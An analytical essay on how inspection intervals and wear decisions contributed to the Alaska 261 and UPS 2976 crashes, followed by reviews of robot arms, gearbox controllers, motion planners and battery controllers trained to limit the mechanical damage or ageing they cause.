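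When Alaska extended the C check interval in 1996, it reviewed the defects that mechanics had written up on five aircraft but did not examine the end play check separately. To justify greasing less often that year, it cited a new industry guideline of 3,600 hours. The people who drew up that guideline had not considered Douglas's earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and Boeing's design engineers didn't know about the change. The FAA accepted both extensions. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003) lists the extensions and the FAA's approval of them as contributing causes of the accident.

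The review was also weak evidence because it covered only five aircraft. After the crash, inspectors found two more badly worn nuts in Alaska's fleet, bringing the total to three in 34 aircraft. If three nuts in 34 were wearing too fast, a random sample of five aircraft would miss all of them 61 percent of the time. In addition, no one had to record end play readings that were within the limit, so a nut could wear at several times the normal rate for years without any sign of it in the records that the airline reviewed.

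### A reading at the limit

In September 1997 the accident aircraft, which had flown 17,699 hours, went to Alaska's base in Oakland for a C check. On the 27th a mechanic and an inspector measured an end play of 0.040 inch, exactly the limit. They wrote a work card, and the plan was to replace the nut. The airline had no jackscrews in stock, and the card cited an engineering order for a different aircraft model. The night shift of the 29th wrote that the departure planned for the next day was doubtful.

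On the 30th the lead mechanic of the night shift crossed out the replacement and ordered a new measurement. Another mechanic and inspector got 0.033 inch five times in a row. The aircraft left on 2 October. Its next end play check was due in March 2000. It crashed at the end of January that year, nearly 9,000 flight hours after its last check.

The lead mechanic followed the rules. He told investigators that 0.040 was within the limit, so nobody should have written the card. But the rule only compared the reading with the limit and did not account for how long the part would fly before the next check. The inspector who took the first reading did consider this, and asked how much further the part could go with the next check two years away.

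A simple projection answers the question. Suppose the end play was 0.007 inch when the part was new, the figure the NTSB assumes where it lacks a measurement. After another 9,550 hours it would be:

- 0.043 inch, starting from 0.033 and wearing at the expected rate;
- 0.047 inch, starting from 0.033 and wearing at the part's own average rate so far;
- 0.058 inch, starting from 0.040 and wearing at the average rate which that reading implies.

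All three are over the limit, so even with the more favourable reading, the nut would probably need replacing before the next check. None of them was reason to expect a crash, because a Boeing manager testified that an assembly with 0.080 inch of end play is still five times stronger than necessary. The nut failed because it then wore at an average of 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours, about twelve times the expected rate.

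The second measurement also didn't show that the first was wrong. The NTSB later found that end play readings could be off by up to 0.030 inch in either direction, and that the tool Alaska had made for the check sometimes gave readings up to 0.005 inch too low. Five matching readings with one tool show that it is consistent, but they don't rule out an error that affects all five.

Repeating only the bad readings biases inspections toward passing parts. Suppose a part is exactly at its limit and measurement errors are random and equally likely in either direction. Mechanics who take one reading will reject the part half the time. If they repeat each bad reading and accept the second result, they will reject it only a quarter of the time.

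Replacing the part would have delayed the aircraft, and Aviation Maintenance Magazine puts the price of a jackscrew and nut at $80,000. A cheaper option was to fly the aircraft and check the nut again soon. The manual for overhauled jackscrews already called for a check every 1,000 hours if a unit went back into service with 0.034 to 0.039 inch of end play. That rule did not apply to the accident unit because it had never been overhauled.

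### The engine mount of Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 freighter lost its left engine as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft climbed to about 30 feet and crashed into buildings beyond the runway. The three pilots and twelve people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later.

A structure called a pylon joins each engine to the wing. At the back of the pylon, two lugs, which are metal plates with a hole through them, hold a spherical bearing. The bearing is a ball inside a ring, called a race, and lets the joint swivel slightly while carrying the load. The aviation news service AIN (2025), citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that both lugs had broken and that both had fatigue cracks and areas where the metal had failed from overload.

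The NTSB's January 2026 *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* adds that the race had split into front and rear halves. Fatigue cracks had started all the way around the edge of a groove on its inside and covered about 75 percent of the broken surface. The race had therefore lost most of its strength gradually, before the remaining metal broke. Aviation Week reports that the lugs broke just after the nose lifted, when the pull on the cracked lug was greatest.

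The aircraft was not overdue for inspection. According to FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet*, it was 34 years old and had flown 92,992 hours and 21,043 cycles (one cycle is a take-off and landing). UPS inspected the mount visually every 72 months, most recently in October 2021, so the next inspection was due in October 2027. Even at Boeing's normal interval of 60 months, it would not have been due until almost a year after the crash. A more detailed inspection, scheduled by number of cycles, was not due yet either.

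### A known defect without a deadline

In a February 2011 letter, Boeing told operators that four races in these bearings had failed on three aircraft, all cracking from the same groove. It added a check to the visual inspection for races sticking out beyond the lugs, which happens only after a race has split and the halves have moved. Boeing also offered a new bearing without the groove, but recommended it only when an old one was no longer serviceable. The letter did not prohibit replacing an old bearing with another of the same design.

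Boeing set no date for removing the old bearings because its review had concluded that a broken race would not endanger a flight. Waiting would have been reasonable if that had been true. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at hearings in May 2026 that they had not realised a failed bearing could lead to the lugs breaking.

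Of the four conditions for taking damage into account, the main one missing here was a realistic estimate of how serious the failure would be. Boeing had evidence of the damage and knew where it started, but it treated the failure as almost harmless. More precise data on how fast the races cracked would probably not have changed its advice. In the Flight 261 accident, everyone understood that losing the nut's threads would be very serious, but the airline had only one unreliable measurement of the damage every 30 months.

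UPS never required the more detailed bearing inspections that Boeing had recommended. Betz (2026) reports in *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* that the airline attributes this to Boeing's assurance about safety. After the crash, UPS examined its other 26 MD-11s and found a bearing race moving out of place on three, according to Lee (2026) in *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*. The defect was thus fairly common in the fleet, though these findings don't show how many of those aircraft would have lost an engine.

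In January the NTSB was still examining how Boeing's letter had reached the maintenance manuals and UPS's own programme, what Boeing and the FAA had written to each other about the bearings, and why the aircraft hardly climbed after losing the engine. The May hearings and the documents published in July partly answered these questions but did not include an official cause. Funk reported in July that the final report might not appear until late 2026 or early 2027. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, told Funk that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance contractor had all contributed, but the NTSB has yet to decide how much responsibility each bears.

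### Decision patterns that a test could reproduce

A test designer could turn these decisions into small problems for a learned planner, each with a choice that looks cheap at the time.

In one scenario, the planner manages a fleet with no recorded failures and can save money by lengthening an inspection interval. The designer would vary whether the record includes wear measurements or only shows that no one has complained. A planner that accounts for slow damage should extend the interval more readily when it has measurements, since parts that wear out gradually don't fail for most of their lives.

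Alaska could lengthen some check intervals by up to 10 percent of their current value without FAA approval, and eight such increases more than double an interval. Its greasing interval grew fivefold between 1987 and 1996 in four steps, and at each step the airline could compare the new interval with the previous one instead of the original. A test could also check whether a planner that refuses to double an interval at once will agree to do it 10 percent at a time.

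When a reading is near its limit, the planner could replace the part, release the machine, measure again or schedule an early recheck. The designer would vary the time until the next inspection and the cost of a delay. Measuring again is sensible if the planner combines all the readings and allows for the tool's error. It is a bad sign if the planner repeats only unfavorable readings and keeps the most favorable result.

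A longer test is needed to see how a planner handles a known defect with no repair deadline. The planner learns that a part has a fault that experts consider harmless, and at each monthly review it can replace the part or wait. One more month adds very little risk, so waiting seems reasonable at every review, and the instructions never make replacement urgent. The old MD-11 bearings stayed in service for more than 14 years after Boeing's letter. The test would show whether the planner sets its own deadline for replacement, or reconsiders whether the fault is harmless when more parts fail.

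### Are these decisions bad only in hindsight?

Judging extended inspection intervals only by accidents makes them look more dangerous than they are, because investigators write long reports about the extensions that end in a crash and hardly anyone studies the many that do no harm. Airlines also can't keep every interval at its original length, since each inspection costs money and takes an aircraft out of service.

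The evidence from Flight 261 partly supports this objection. The NTSB accepted that grease normally stayed effective for the full eight months, because otherwise nuts would have worn too fast across Alaska's whole MD-80 fleet. In a 1991 survey by the manufacturer, airlines reported greasing their DC-9s every 1,329 hours on average, with 0.0011 inch of wear per 1,000 hours, and their MD-80s every 804 hours, with 0.0013 inch. The two models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the longer interval itself increased wear.

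The longer interval made a missed greasing more dangerous. If mechanics grease a part every 500 hours and miss one greasing, the old grease has to last 1,000 hours. With an interval of 2,550 hours, it has to last 5,100. An airline can learn little about this risk from a good service record if its mechanics have greased the part properly on most of the aircraft.

The NTSB wants anyone seeking an extension to have evidence about the particular task, consider what the original designers assumed, and leave a margin for work that mechanics miss or do badly. For cracks, designers commonly leave time for at least two inspections before a part fails. The same standard can be applied to the nut using a wear rate of 0.0057 inch per 1,000 hours, which an airline reported for one nut in 1990, before the crash.

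Suppose a nut just passes its check at 0.040 inch, which is about 0.033 inch of actual wear. The threads begin to give way at about 0.093 inch of wear, and at the 1990 rate the remaining 0.060 inch would take about 10,500 hours to wear away. Alaska's 1985 interval of 5,000 hours leaves time for two more checks, but its extended intervals of 6,400 and 9,550 hours leave time for only one, as does the manufacturer's recommended 7,200. By this standard, both of Alaska's extensions were careless, and so was the manufacturer's recommendation.

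The calculation still uses some hindsight, because the NTSB worked out the figure of 0.093 inch after the accident. It may also underestimate both the existing wear and the future wear rate. If the reading was 0.030 inch too low, even the 1985 interval leaves time for only one check. Wear can also be faster than the past maximum. A Hawaiian Airlines nut with grit in its grease later wore at 0.015 inch per 1,000 hours, which is why the NTSB doubted that even the new interval of 2,000 hours was short enough.

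For the MD-11 bearing, the most important evidence concerned the consequences of a failure. Boeing's advice was sound only if the lugs could safely carry the load with a split race between them. Engineers could have tested this by measuring the extra stress on the lugs and by looking for cracks in the lugs of the three aircraft whose races had failed by 2011.

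## Robots trained or programmed to limit the damage they cause

On the two aircraft, people decided how long worn parts stayed in service. The way a robot moves can wear out its equipment, so its designers have to build any protection into its training or planning software. Researchers have done this with an arm that uses plastic tools, with a gearbox controller and with a planner for an arm's movements.

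### How a robot arm learns to spare its tool

A robot on the Moon or in a collapsed building can't carry a special tool for every job, and replacing a broken tool is slow and expensive. In *Prolonging Tool Life*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to do two jobs with general-purpose plastic tools while making the tools last. One job is to push a 2-kilogram cylinder across a carpet to a target, and the other is to press down a door handle and pull the door open to 30 degrees. The tools have thick and thin regions, so how long they last depends on which part touches the object.

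The arm practised in simulation for 2,500 attempts, or episodes, of 20 steps each for pushing and 6 for doors. After each episode, software calculated the damage to the tool:

1. The simulation supplies the forces on the tool throughout the episode.
2. Finite element analysis, which divides an object into many small elements, calculates how the stress in each element changed over time.
3. Rainflow counting turns each stress record into a list of load cycles.
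4. The plastic's stress-life curve and Miner's rule turn those cycles into damage D for each element.
5. Each element's remaining life is 1/D − 1 episodes, and the element with the shortest life determines the life of the tool.

For example, if one push uses up 0.002 of the life of the most heavily loaded element, the tool should survive 499 more pushes like it.

The arm receives a task reward at every step, which depends on how close the object is to the target or how far the door is open. At the end of a successful episode it also receives a life reward:

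life reward = (L − L_low) / (L_high − L_low)

L is the tool's remaining life after the episode, and L_low and L_high are low and high values of L from recent experience. A failed episode earns no life reward, because otherwise the arm could earn a high reward by never touching the object.

It is hard to tell from one reward at the end of a push which of its 20 movements strained the tool. Wu and colleagues also give earlier steps credit for the reward, reducing it by 5 percent for each step back from the end, so the first step gets a little over a third as much as the last. This does not identify the harmful movement, since a harmless last step gets more credit than a rough early one, but over many episodes the learner can learn which movements tend to go with long tool life. The tool may not break for another thousand episodes, but the reward reflects the damage within the same episode,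 so an ordinary discount factor of 0.99 is enough despite the delay.

### Why the reward scale has to adapt

Before training, nobody knows whether a tool will survive 50 uses or 50,000. If the designers set the life reward's scale at 0 to 100,000 uses and tools actually last between 200 and 1,000, the life rewards fall between 0.002 and 0.01, and the task reward far outweighs them. If the designers choose 200 to 300 instead, a life of 1,000 uses gives a reward of 8, which could far outweigh the task reward.

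Wu and colleagues adjust the scale to recent results. They keep the tool lives from up to 500 recent successful episodes and calculate the 5th and 95th percentiles. After every episode, they move L_low and L_high a fifth of the way towards those values to avoid sudden jumps. A life of 600 earns 0.5 when the limits are 200 and 1,000, but −0.17 once the arm has improved and the limits have risen to 800 and 2,000, so the arm has to keep improving.

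For comparison, they also trained arms with a fixed life reward of 1 − 1/L, and tool life improved only a little. This was a weak baseline, because a life of 100 earns 0.99 and a life of 1,000 earns 0.999. Since 1/L is almost equal to the damage D, the formula amounts to a penalty of one unit of reward for using up a whole tool, and the experiment shows that such a small penalty has little effect. A fixed penalty based on the cost of a new tool might have worked, and it would have made the arm more careful with expensive tools. The adaptive scale doesn't do this, because it gives tool life about the same weight whatever the tool costs.

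Rewarding the predicted life after each episode can also favour behaviour that breaks the tool sooner. Suppose half of an arm's pushes use 0.001 of the tool's life and the other half use 0.01. The predicted lives are 999 and 99 pushes, which average 549. But the average damage is 0.0055 per push, so the tool breaks after about 182 pushes. If every push used 0.003, the tool would last 333 pushes, but the arm would earn a smaller reward because the predicted life would be only 332.

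### Simulated gains and broken tools

In simulated pushing, the predicted tool life was 1.33 to 8.01 times as long for the arm trained for tool life as for a baseline arm rewarded only for the task, depending on which of four tools they used. For opening doors, it was 4.61 and 6.49 times as long with two of those tools. (The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 12.54, which doesn't match its results.) Both arms pushed the cylinder about equally close to the target and always opened the door. With one tool, the baseline arm rotated the tool and hooked the door handle with a weak part, while the arm trained for tool life pressed straight down with a stronger part.

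Wu and colleagues then moved the policies to a real arm without further training and repeated each job until the tool broke. They used 3D-printed copies of two tools, with small notches to make them fail sooner. Each figure below is an average of three trials, and "over" means that they stopped the test before the tool broke.

| Job and tool | Uses, task reward only | Uses, with life reward | Gain |
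|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 | 1.99 times |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | over 900 | over 3 times |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | over 1,900 | over 3 times |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 | 1.57 times |

The results are good evidence that the training protects real tools. Three trials are few, but the differences are much larger than the standard deviation between trials, which was at most 88 uses. The tools also tended to break where the simulation had predicted the shortest life.

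The simulation is less reliable at predicting how much longer the tools last. For the door and tool 2, it predicted a life 6.49 times as long, but the real life was 1.57 times as long. Part of the gap could come from averaging predicted lives, which overstates the life of a tool that gets both gentle and rough use. Small errors in stress also become large errors in life. With the exponent of 5 from the earlier example, lasting 6.49 times as long requires 31 percent less stress, and lasting 1.57 times as long requires 9 percent less.

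### Why minimising torque did worse

Rewarding the arm for using little torque, the twisting force where the tool meets the arm, would be simpler than calculating the stress in every element. Wu and colleagues tried this with the same adaptive scale. Tools 1, 3 and 4 lasted somewhat longer than with the baseline arm, but the method did poorly on tool 2, and tool 4 did not last nearly as long as with the arm trained for tool life.

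Torque measures how hard the arm works, but not where the force goes inside the tool. The low-torque arm sometimes used contact points that put the highest stress on the tool. In a flat bar, for example, halving the thickness quadruples the stress from a given bending load. Half the load on a bar half as thick therefore causes twice the stress, and 32 times the damage if damage rises with the fifth power of stress. A planner that minimises torque, energy or speed may reduce wear in many cases, but designers can't assume that it will.

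### What the arm doesn't observe

The pushing policy receives only four numbers, which give the arm tip's position relative to the object and the object's position relative to the target. The door policy receives five, which give the tool's position and angle and the angles of the handle and the door. None of these numbers describes the tool's condition, so the arm handles a tool the same way on its 1,600th use as on its first.

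This can waste much of a tool's life, because the tool fails as soon as one element does, even if the others are nearly new. Suppose pushing with the left side uses up 1/1,000 of one element's life, and pushing with the right side uses up 1/900 of another's. An arm that always uses the left side gets 1,000 pushes. One that switched sides just before the left side failed would get almost 1,900, but timing the switch would require measuring or estimating the left side's wear.

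Wu and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest a higher-level controller that chooses between several trained policies according to the estimated wear. But their estimate depends on simulated stresses, which aren't available to the real robot while it works.

A learned controller can use indirect signs of damage instead. Henss, Gretzinger and colleagues, in *Learning an Optimal Operational Strategy for Service Life Extension of Gear Wheels*, trained one for a simulated gearbox whose gear teeth develop small pits, usually with one tooth much worse than the rest. The controller receives the gearbox's vibration signal and learns to lower the torque when the weakest tooth carries the load and raise it for the others, while keeping the power transmitted per turn the same. It is rewarded for extending the gearbox's running time.

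The gears lasted 8.24 percent longer on average, compared with 20.46 percent for an ideal strategy that knows where the damage is. The simulation tracked wear only on the weakest tooth and left out any damage from the extra load on the other teeth, so the gain could be smaller in a real gearbox.

### A planner that weights joints by their remaining life

The RUL-aware RRT* planner, which appeared earlier because its wear penalty was so small for healthy joints, is a useful comparison because it tracks damage but learns nothing. Li and colleagues wrote all its rules by hand. It grows a tree of random arm positions from the starting position, connects each new one by the cheapest route it has found, and reconnects older ones when a cheaper route appears. The cost of a movement is

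cost = Σ|Δq_j| + Σ γ_j·|Δq_j| / RUL_j

Here Δq_j is the rotation of joint j and RUL_j is its remaining life. The weight γ_j averages 1 across the joints and is higher for weaker joints. The first sum favours short paths, and the second penalises the use of worn joints. In the earlier example, the second sum increased the total penalty for moving a joint with 100 units of life left by about 5 percent. If that joint had only 10 units left, the increase would be about 60 percent.

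After each task, the planner adds every joint's rotation to that joint's running total θ and recalculates its remaining life:

RUL = 1000·(1 − θ/1000)^p

The planner then uses the new values to plan the next path. Li and colleagues tested three wear curves, with p = 0.8, 1 and 1.5, on a simulated six-joint arm doing pick-and-place tasks. They compared the planner with ordinary RRT*, which only searches for short paths. The two middle columns of figures are for p = 0.8, and the last column gives the range over all three curves.

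| Life of the joints at the start | Measure | Ordinary planner | Life-weighted planner | Gain, all curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Weakest joint's life after 80 tasks | 704 | 733 | 0.5 to 4.1% |
| Between 400 and 1,000 | Weakest joint's life after 80 tasks | 164 | 203 | 24 to 29% |
| One 100, five 1,000 | Tasks before the first failure | 18.7 | 27.7 | 48 to 57% |

The gains with one weak joint look like three separate successes, but they are really one. A joint with a life of 100 has 56, 100 or 215 units of rotation left, depending on the curve. Dividing by the number of tasks shows that the ordinary planner turned the weak joint about 3 units per task under every curve, and the life-weighted planner turned it about 2. The curve only changed how much rotation the joint had left at the start. (Li and colleagues describe p = 1.5 as wear that speeds up near failure, but in their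 formula it slows down.)

Each task fixes the joint angles at the start and the end, so each joint must turn by at least the difference between them. The planner can therefore reduce the weak joint's rotation only by removing detours, not by shifting necessary rotation to other joints. Since it saved a third, at least a third of the weak joint's rotation under the ordinary planner was unnecessary.

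As with the healthy joints, the gain may come more from how the new planner measures length than from its wear penalty, which is small for most of the weak joint's remaining life. Ordinary RRT* uses straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared rotations. If one joint turns by 1 unit, an unnecessary 0.2 units in another joint adds only 2 percent to that distance but 20 percent to the sum of rotations, which the new planner uses. The new measure therefore discourages unnecessary rotation more strongly in every joint, whether healthy or weak.

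The totals for all six joints could help distinguish between the two explanations, but they contradict each other. Li and colleagues report that with their planner the joints used up slightly more life and also had more left at the end, though the two amounts must add up to the same starting total. If the joints did have more life left, the arm moved less overall, which suggests that the new measure of length explains the result. Running the new planner without the wear penalty would show which explanation is right.

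### Distance without load

The planner's wear model ignores load. In a shorter paper on the same planner, Li and colleagues say they use rotation as a simple substitute for wear, assuming that payload and speed are comparable. They collected no torque, temperature or vibration data, and caution that they haven't shown that the arm can keep to a strict production schedule.

The assumption is doubtful for joints on the same arm. The shoulder carries the whole arm, while the wrist carries only the gripper and whatever it holds. With an exponent of 5, a part that goes through half as many load cycles at 20 percent higher stress takes 24 percent more damage. If the planner chose a path that used the shoulder more and the wrist less, it could estimate less wear while the real arm wore out faster. Torque would be a better substitute than distance, but the plastic tools show that even torque can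 be misleading.

### Leo, a robot that wore itself out by learning

Wu and colleagues used simulation for practice, so it broke no real tools. With real tools that lasted between 281 and 844 uses, 2,500 practice attempts would have broken roughly three to nine. Leo, a two-legged walking robot at Delft University of Technology, learned on its own hardware. Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, reports that Leo could walk for more than eight hours with a preprogrammed controller. It broke down every half hour on average when it used reinforcement learning to improve a walk, and every five minutes when it learned from scratch.

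The weak point was usually an aluminium gear in the motors' gearboxes. Neighbouring gears have a small gap between their teeth, so the teeth hit each other whenever the motor reverses its torque. A robot learning from scratch has to explore by trying actions to find out what they do. Leo chose a new motor voltage 30 times a second, at first almost at random, so its gear teeth hit each other very often.

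In *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (2017), Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues simulated Leo with nine strategies for choosing actions and used Miner's rule to add up the damage from torque reversals. The motors had seven voltage levels. The table shows results for four of the nine strategies, averaged over 50 runs.

| How the robot explores | Gear lives used up | Falls | Walking reward |
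|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional random voltage (the standard method) | 79 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| Only voltages within one level of the last | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| Only voltages within two levels of the last | 4.9 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| Slowly varying noise added to the best voltage | 58 | 15,919 | 3,501 |

Limiting each change to one voltage level reduced gear fatigue by about 98 percent, but the robot fell more often. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that catching a stumble may require a sudden reversal, which the limit prevents. With a limit of two levels, the gears fatigued less and the robot fell less often than with the standard method, and its walking reward was only slightly lower. A simple limit on voltage changes can therefore prevent most of this damage, though the robot learns nothing about wear from it.

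By the same calculation, the walk learned with the standard method would wear out a gear in about 12 minutes, even after the random exploration stopped. The walk learned with the one-level limit would take almost 12 hours. The reward was for fast, energy-efficient walking and didn't depend on how much fatigue the gears had accumulated, so the simulated robot had no reason to avoid reversals.

Meijdam ran random voltages through three real gearboxes, which lasted 12,180 seconds on average, about 41 times the predicted 298 seconds. If the simulation overestimates damage by the same factor, the standard method uses up about two gears instead of 79. Torque reversals alone probably didn't break Leo's gearboxes in five minutes. Meijdam suggests that falls and footsteps may have done more of the damage, or that the bench test did not reproduce the conditions of learning. The comparison between methods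 is more reliable than the number of gears, but it covers only damage from torque reversals.

### The four conditions in each case

| System | Damage state | Link from action to damage | Cost for damage | Late cost reaches the present choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using arm (Wu and colleagues) | None | Detailed stress calculation, in training only | Reward for tool life | Yes, in every episode |
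| Gearbox controller (Henss and colleagues) | Indirect, through vibration | Learned, but only for the weakest tooth | Reward for added life | Yes, as the gearbox runs |
| Motion planner (Li and colleagues) | Running total for each joint | Rotation only, without load | Small until a joint is almost worn out | Yes, in every movement |
| Leo with the standard method (Koryakovskiy and colleagues) | None | None | None | No |

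A robot could combine the tool-using arm's approach with the motion planner's by keeping a running total of damage for every element of its tool. It would add the calculated damage after each use, just as the planner adds up rotation. This would require a stress simulation running alongside the real work and occasional inspections to correct the total, but no damage sensor.

The most useful addition to Leo's reward would be an immediate penalty for each torque reversal, based on the share of gear life it uses up. The fatigue calculation already gives that share. Leo's learner had an effective horizon of about nine seconds, so even a large penalty for a gear breaking several minutes later would have carried almost no weight. Unlike a fixed limit on voltage changes, a penalty for each reversal would still let the robot reverse a motor suddenly to avoid a more damaging fall.

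## Learned battery controllers that pay for ageing

The reward used to train Leo's learner included no penalty for gear wear. Battery controllers are more often penalized for wear, because the owner knows the price of a new battery and can work out how much of the old one's life each use consumes. A grid or home battery earns money by storing electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Reinforcement learning can train a controller to time these trades, and the reward can easily subtract the cost of ageing from the income because both are measured in money.

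### Ageing with time and with use

A lithium-ion battery loses capacity even when nobody uses it, partly because a film grows on one electrode and traps lithium. Heat and a high charge level speed this up. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) trains a controller for a house with an electric car and models this loss as growing with the square root of time. A battery that lost 2 percent in its first year would take three more years to lose another 2 percent.

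Ageing with use depends mainly on the depth of discharge, the share of capacity that leaves the battery and returns in one cycle. Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation…*, use this formula for a common type of cell:

share of life used by one cycle = 0.000524 · depth^2.03

A cycle at 80 percent depth uses 1/3,000 of the battery's life. Two cycles at 40 percent depth move the same energy but together do half the damage.

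A battery ages even when it isn't trading power. In *Unlocking Extra Value from Grid Batteries Using Advanced Models*, Reniers, Mulder and Howey (2020) used laboratory data to estimate that a cell loses 0.0067 percent of its capacity in a full cycle and 0.00042 percent in each hour it sits fully charged. Sixteen hours at full charge therefore age the cell about as much as a full cycle.

### A trade that loses money after ageing

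Suppose a home battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours and costs $3,000 to replace. Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour at night and sells for 20 cents in the evening. Leaving out conversion losses and ageing with time, the formula gives these results for one night's trade:

| Depth of the cycle | Income | Cost of ageing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 cents | 100 cents | −20 cents |
| 40% | 40 cents | 24 cents | +16 cents |
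| 20% | 20 cents | 6 cents | +14 cents |

A controller that ignores ageing makes the deepest trade every night and loses 20 cents each time. The best depth is about 32 percent.

### Why the charge level is not enough

The formula gives the ageing cost of a whole cycle, but a controller decides one step at a time. Suppose the battery is at 50 percent charge and selling one more kilowatt-hour would take it to 40 percent. If the discharge began at 60 percent, the sale deepens the cycle from 10 to 20 percent and adds 4.5 cents of ageing. If it began at 90 percent, the sale deepens the cycle from 40 to 50 percent and adds 14 cents. The kilowatt-hour earns 10 cents either way, so the same sale at the same charge level makes money in the first case and loses money in the second.

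Remembering only the last turning point doesn't solve this. If the battery falls from 90 to 50 percent, recovers to 60 and falls again, the small cycle closes when the level returns to 50. The original discharge from 90 percent then resumes, and the next kilowatt-hour costs 14 cents instead of 4.5.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything that affects the next reward. A state made up of only charge level and electricity price breaks that assumption. In *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026) point out that if the penalty for a cycle's wear is subtracted only when the cycle closes, penalties are rare and late, which makes learning slow and unstable.

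### Three ways to price ageing

The simplest remedy is a flat fee for each unit of energy, which needs no memory. It can help the controller decide whether to trade, but not how deeply to discharge the battery. The example battery should deliver 3,000 cycles of 8 kilowatt-hours, so its fee is $3,000/24,000, or 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. With a price gap of 10 cents, a controller that pays this fee never trades and misses the 16 cents it could have earned. With a gap of 15 cents, it makes the full 80 percent trade and nets 20 cents, although a 48 percent trade would net 37.

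The second remedy is to give the controller a memory of past charge levels. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, Kwon and Zhu (2021) give it the levels at the last three turning points, which are enough to apply the rainflow-counting test and find where the open cycle began. At each step the controller pays for the increase in that cycle's cost, as in the 4.5-cent and 14-cent steps above. Srinivasa and colleagues keep a longer list of turning points because several unfinished cycles can be nested.

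Cycle counting still needs a formula for the cost of each cycle, and researchers disagree about that formula. Kwon and Zhu's includes a fixed cost for every cycle, however shallow, so one full cycle is about 4 percent cheaper than two cycles of half the depth. Under the formula of Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues, the full cycle is twice as expensive as the two shallower ones. Kwon and Zhu state that their step-by-step costs add up exactly to their formula, but each step counts only the increase in cost, so the fixed part drops out. Without it, the full cycle is 46 percent more expensive, which is why their controller still learned to avoid deep cycles.

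The third remedy is a learned ageing model, which replaces the formula with a neural network trained on laboratory cells. *Learning to control a battery through reinforcement* (Neves, Čović and Cremer, 2025) uses a network that estimates battery health from past current and voltage. On cells cycled to failure in a laboratory, its typical error was 2.5 percentage points of health, compared with 5.3 for a physics simulation and 12.0 for a model with a constant loss per cycle. *User-centric Vehicle-to-Grid Optimization…* (2025) applies the idea to cars whose owners sell power back to the grid. The paper restricts the shape of the network so that a planner can search it reliably for the best charging rate.

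### Flat fees against cycle counting

Kwon and Zhu trained one controller with a flat fee for ageing and another with ageing costs based on cycle counting, using seven days of real electricity prices from Texas and signals from a grid operator that pays for batteries to steady the grid. On 60 test days, the cycle-counting controller earned the higher total reward on 73 percent of days, and on 82 percent when the cost of ageing was doubled. Nearly all of the advantage came from less ageing rather than better trading. The test favoured the cycle-counting controller because the score used the same ageing formula that the controller was trained on.

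Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues compared more methods on ten simulated days and scored them all by exact cycle counting. The "stepped fee" in the table is a simplified form of cycle counting that charges a higher fee for using deeper layers of the battery.

| Method | Net electricity cost | Ageing cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimiser, stepped fee | $28.55 | $0.58 | $29.13 |
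| Conventional optimiser, flat fee | $28.52 | $1.29 | $29.81 |
| Neural network, exact cycle counting | $29.01 | $0.62 | $29.63 |
| Neural network, stepped fee | $31.35 | $0.15 | $31.50 |
| Reinforcement learning, ageing cost at day's end | $34.18 | $0.16 | $34.34 |

The flat fee caused about twice as much ageing as the stepped fee for almost the same electricity cost, as the worked example suggests. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues attribute the second neural network's poor result to the stepped fee, but the conventional optimiser used the same fee and had the lowest total of all. The fee alone therefore can't explain the poor result, and the problem is probably related to training a network on it.

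Reinforcement learning did worst because it lost money on bad trades. The delay in the ageing cost doesn't seem to explain the result, since the controller aged the battery very little. Before a safety filter corrected them, its plans also broke the battery's charge limits on four of the ten days.

The neural network with exact cycle counting also ran on a year of real household data from ten homes. Electricity and ageing together cost $16,533 with the network, $16,000 with the optimiser and $20,600 without batteries. The network needed about a minute for all 3,650 days, while the optimiser needed almost ten hours. However, the simulation counted ageing only as a cost and never reduced the batteries' capacity.

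### A controller that knows its battery is ageing

Neves and colleagues simulated a 7 kilowatt-hour home battery that lost capacity as it aged, and ran it until its health fell to 80 percent. They used hourly Portuguese electricity prices from July 2023, rescaled to between 0 and 10 cents. They compared a controller trained on a battery that never aged with one trained on an ageing battery and given its current health as an input. The table gives averages over ten runs, corrected so that each day ends at the charge level where it began.

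| | Trained without ageing | Trained with ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Battery life | 3,423 days | 4,110 days |
| Total income | €321 | €352 |
| Income per day | 9.4 cents | 8.6 cents |

The second controller earned less each day but kept the battery working 687 days longer. That gain is larger than the reported spreads between runs, 447 and 361 days, though the two ranges overlap. The €31 gain in total income is much less certain and could be chance, since the spreads are €43 and €85.

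Neither controller was penalised for ageing the battery. Both were rewarded for buying below the day's median price and selling above it, and penalised for such things as leaving the allowed charge range. The discount factor of 0.9 per hour gave them a horizon of ten hours, while the battery lasts about ten years. The second controller seems to have protected the battery by accident. The battery's upper charge limit fell as it lost capacity, and a controller that learned to stay below the limit also kept the voltage lower, which slows ageing. In terms of the four conditions, this controller had a damage state but no penalty for damage, and adding the penalty might have helped much more.

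### What a lost percent of capacity is worth

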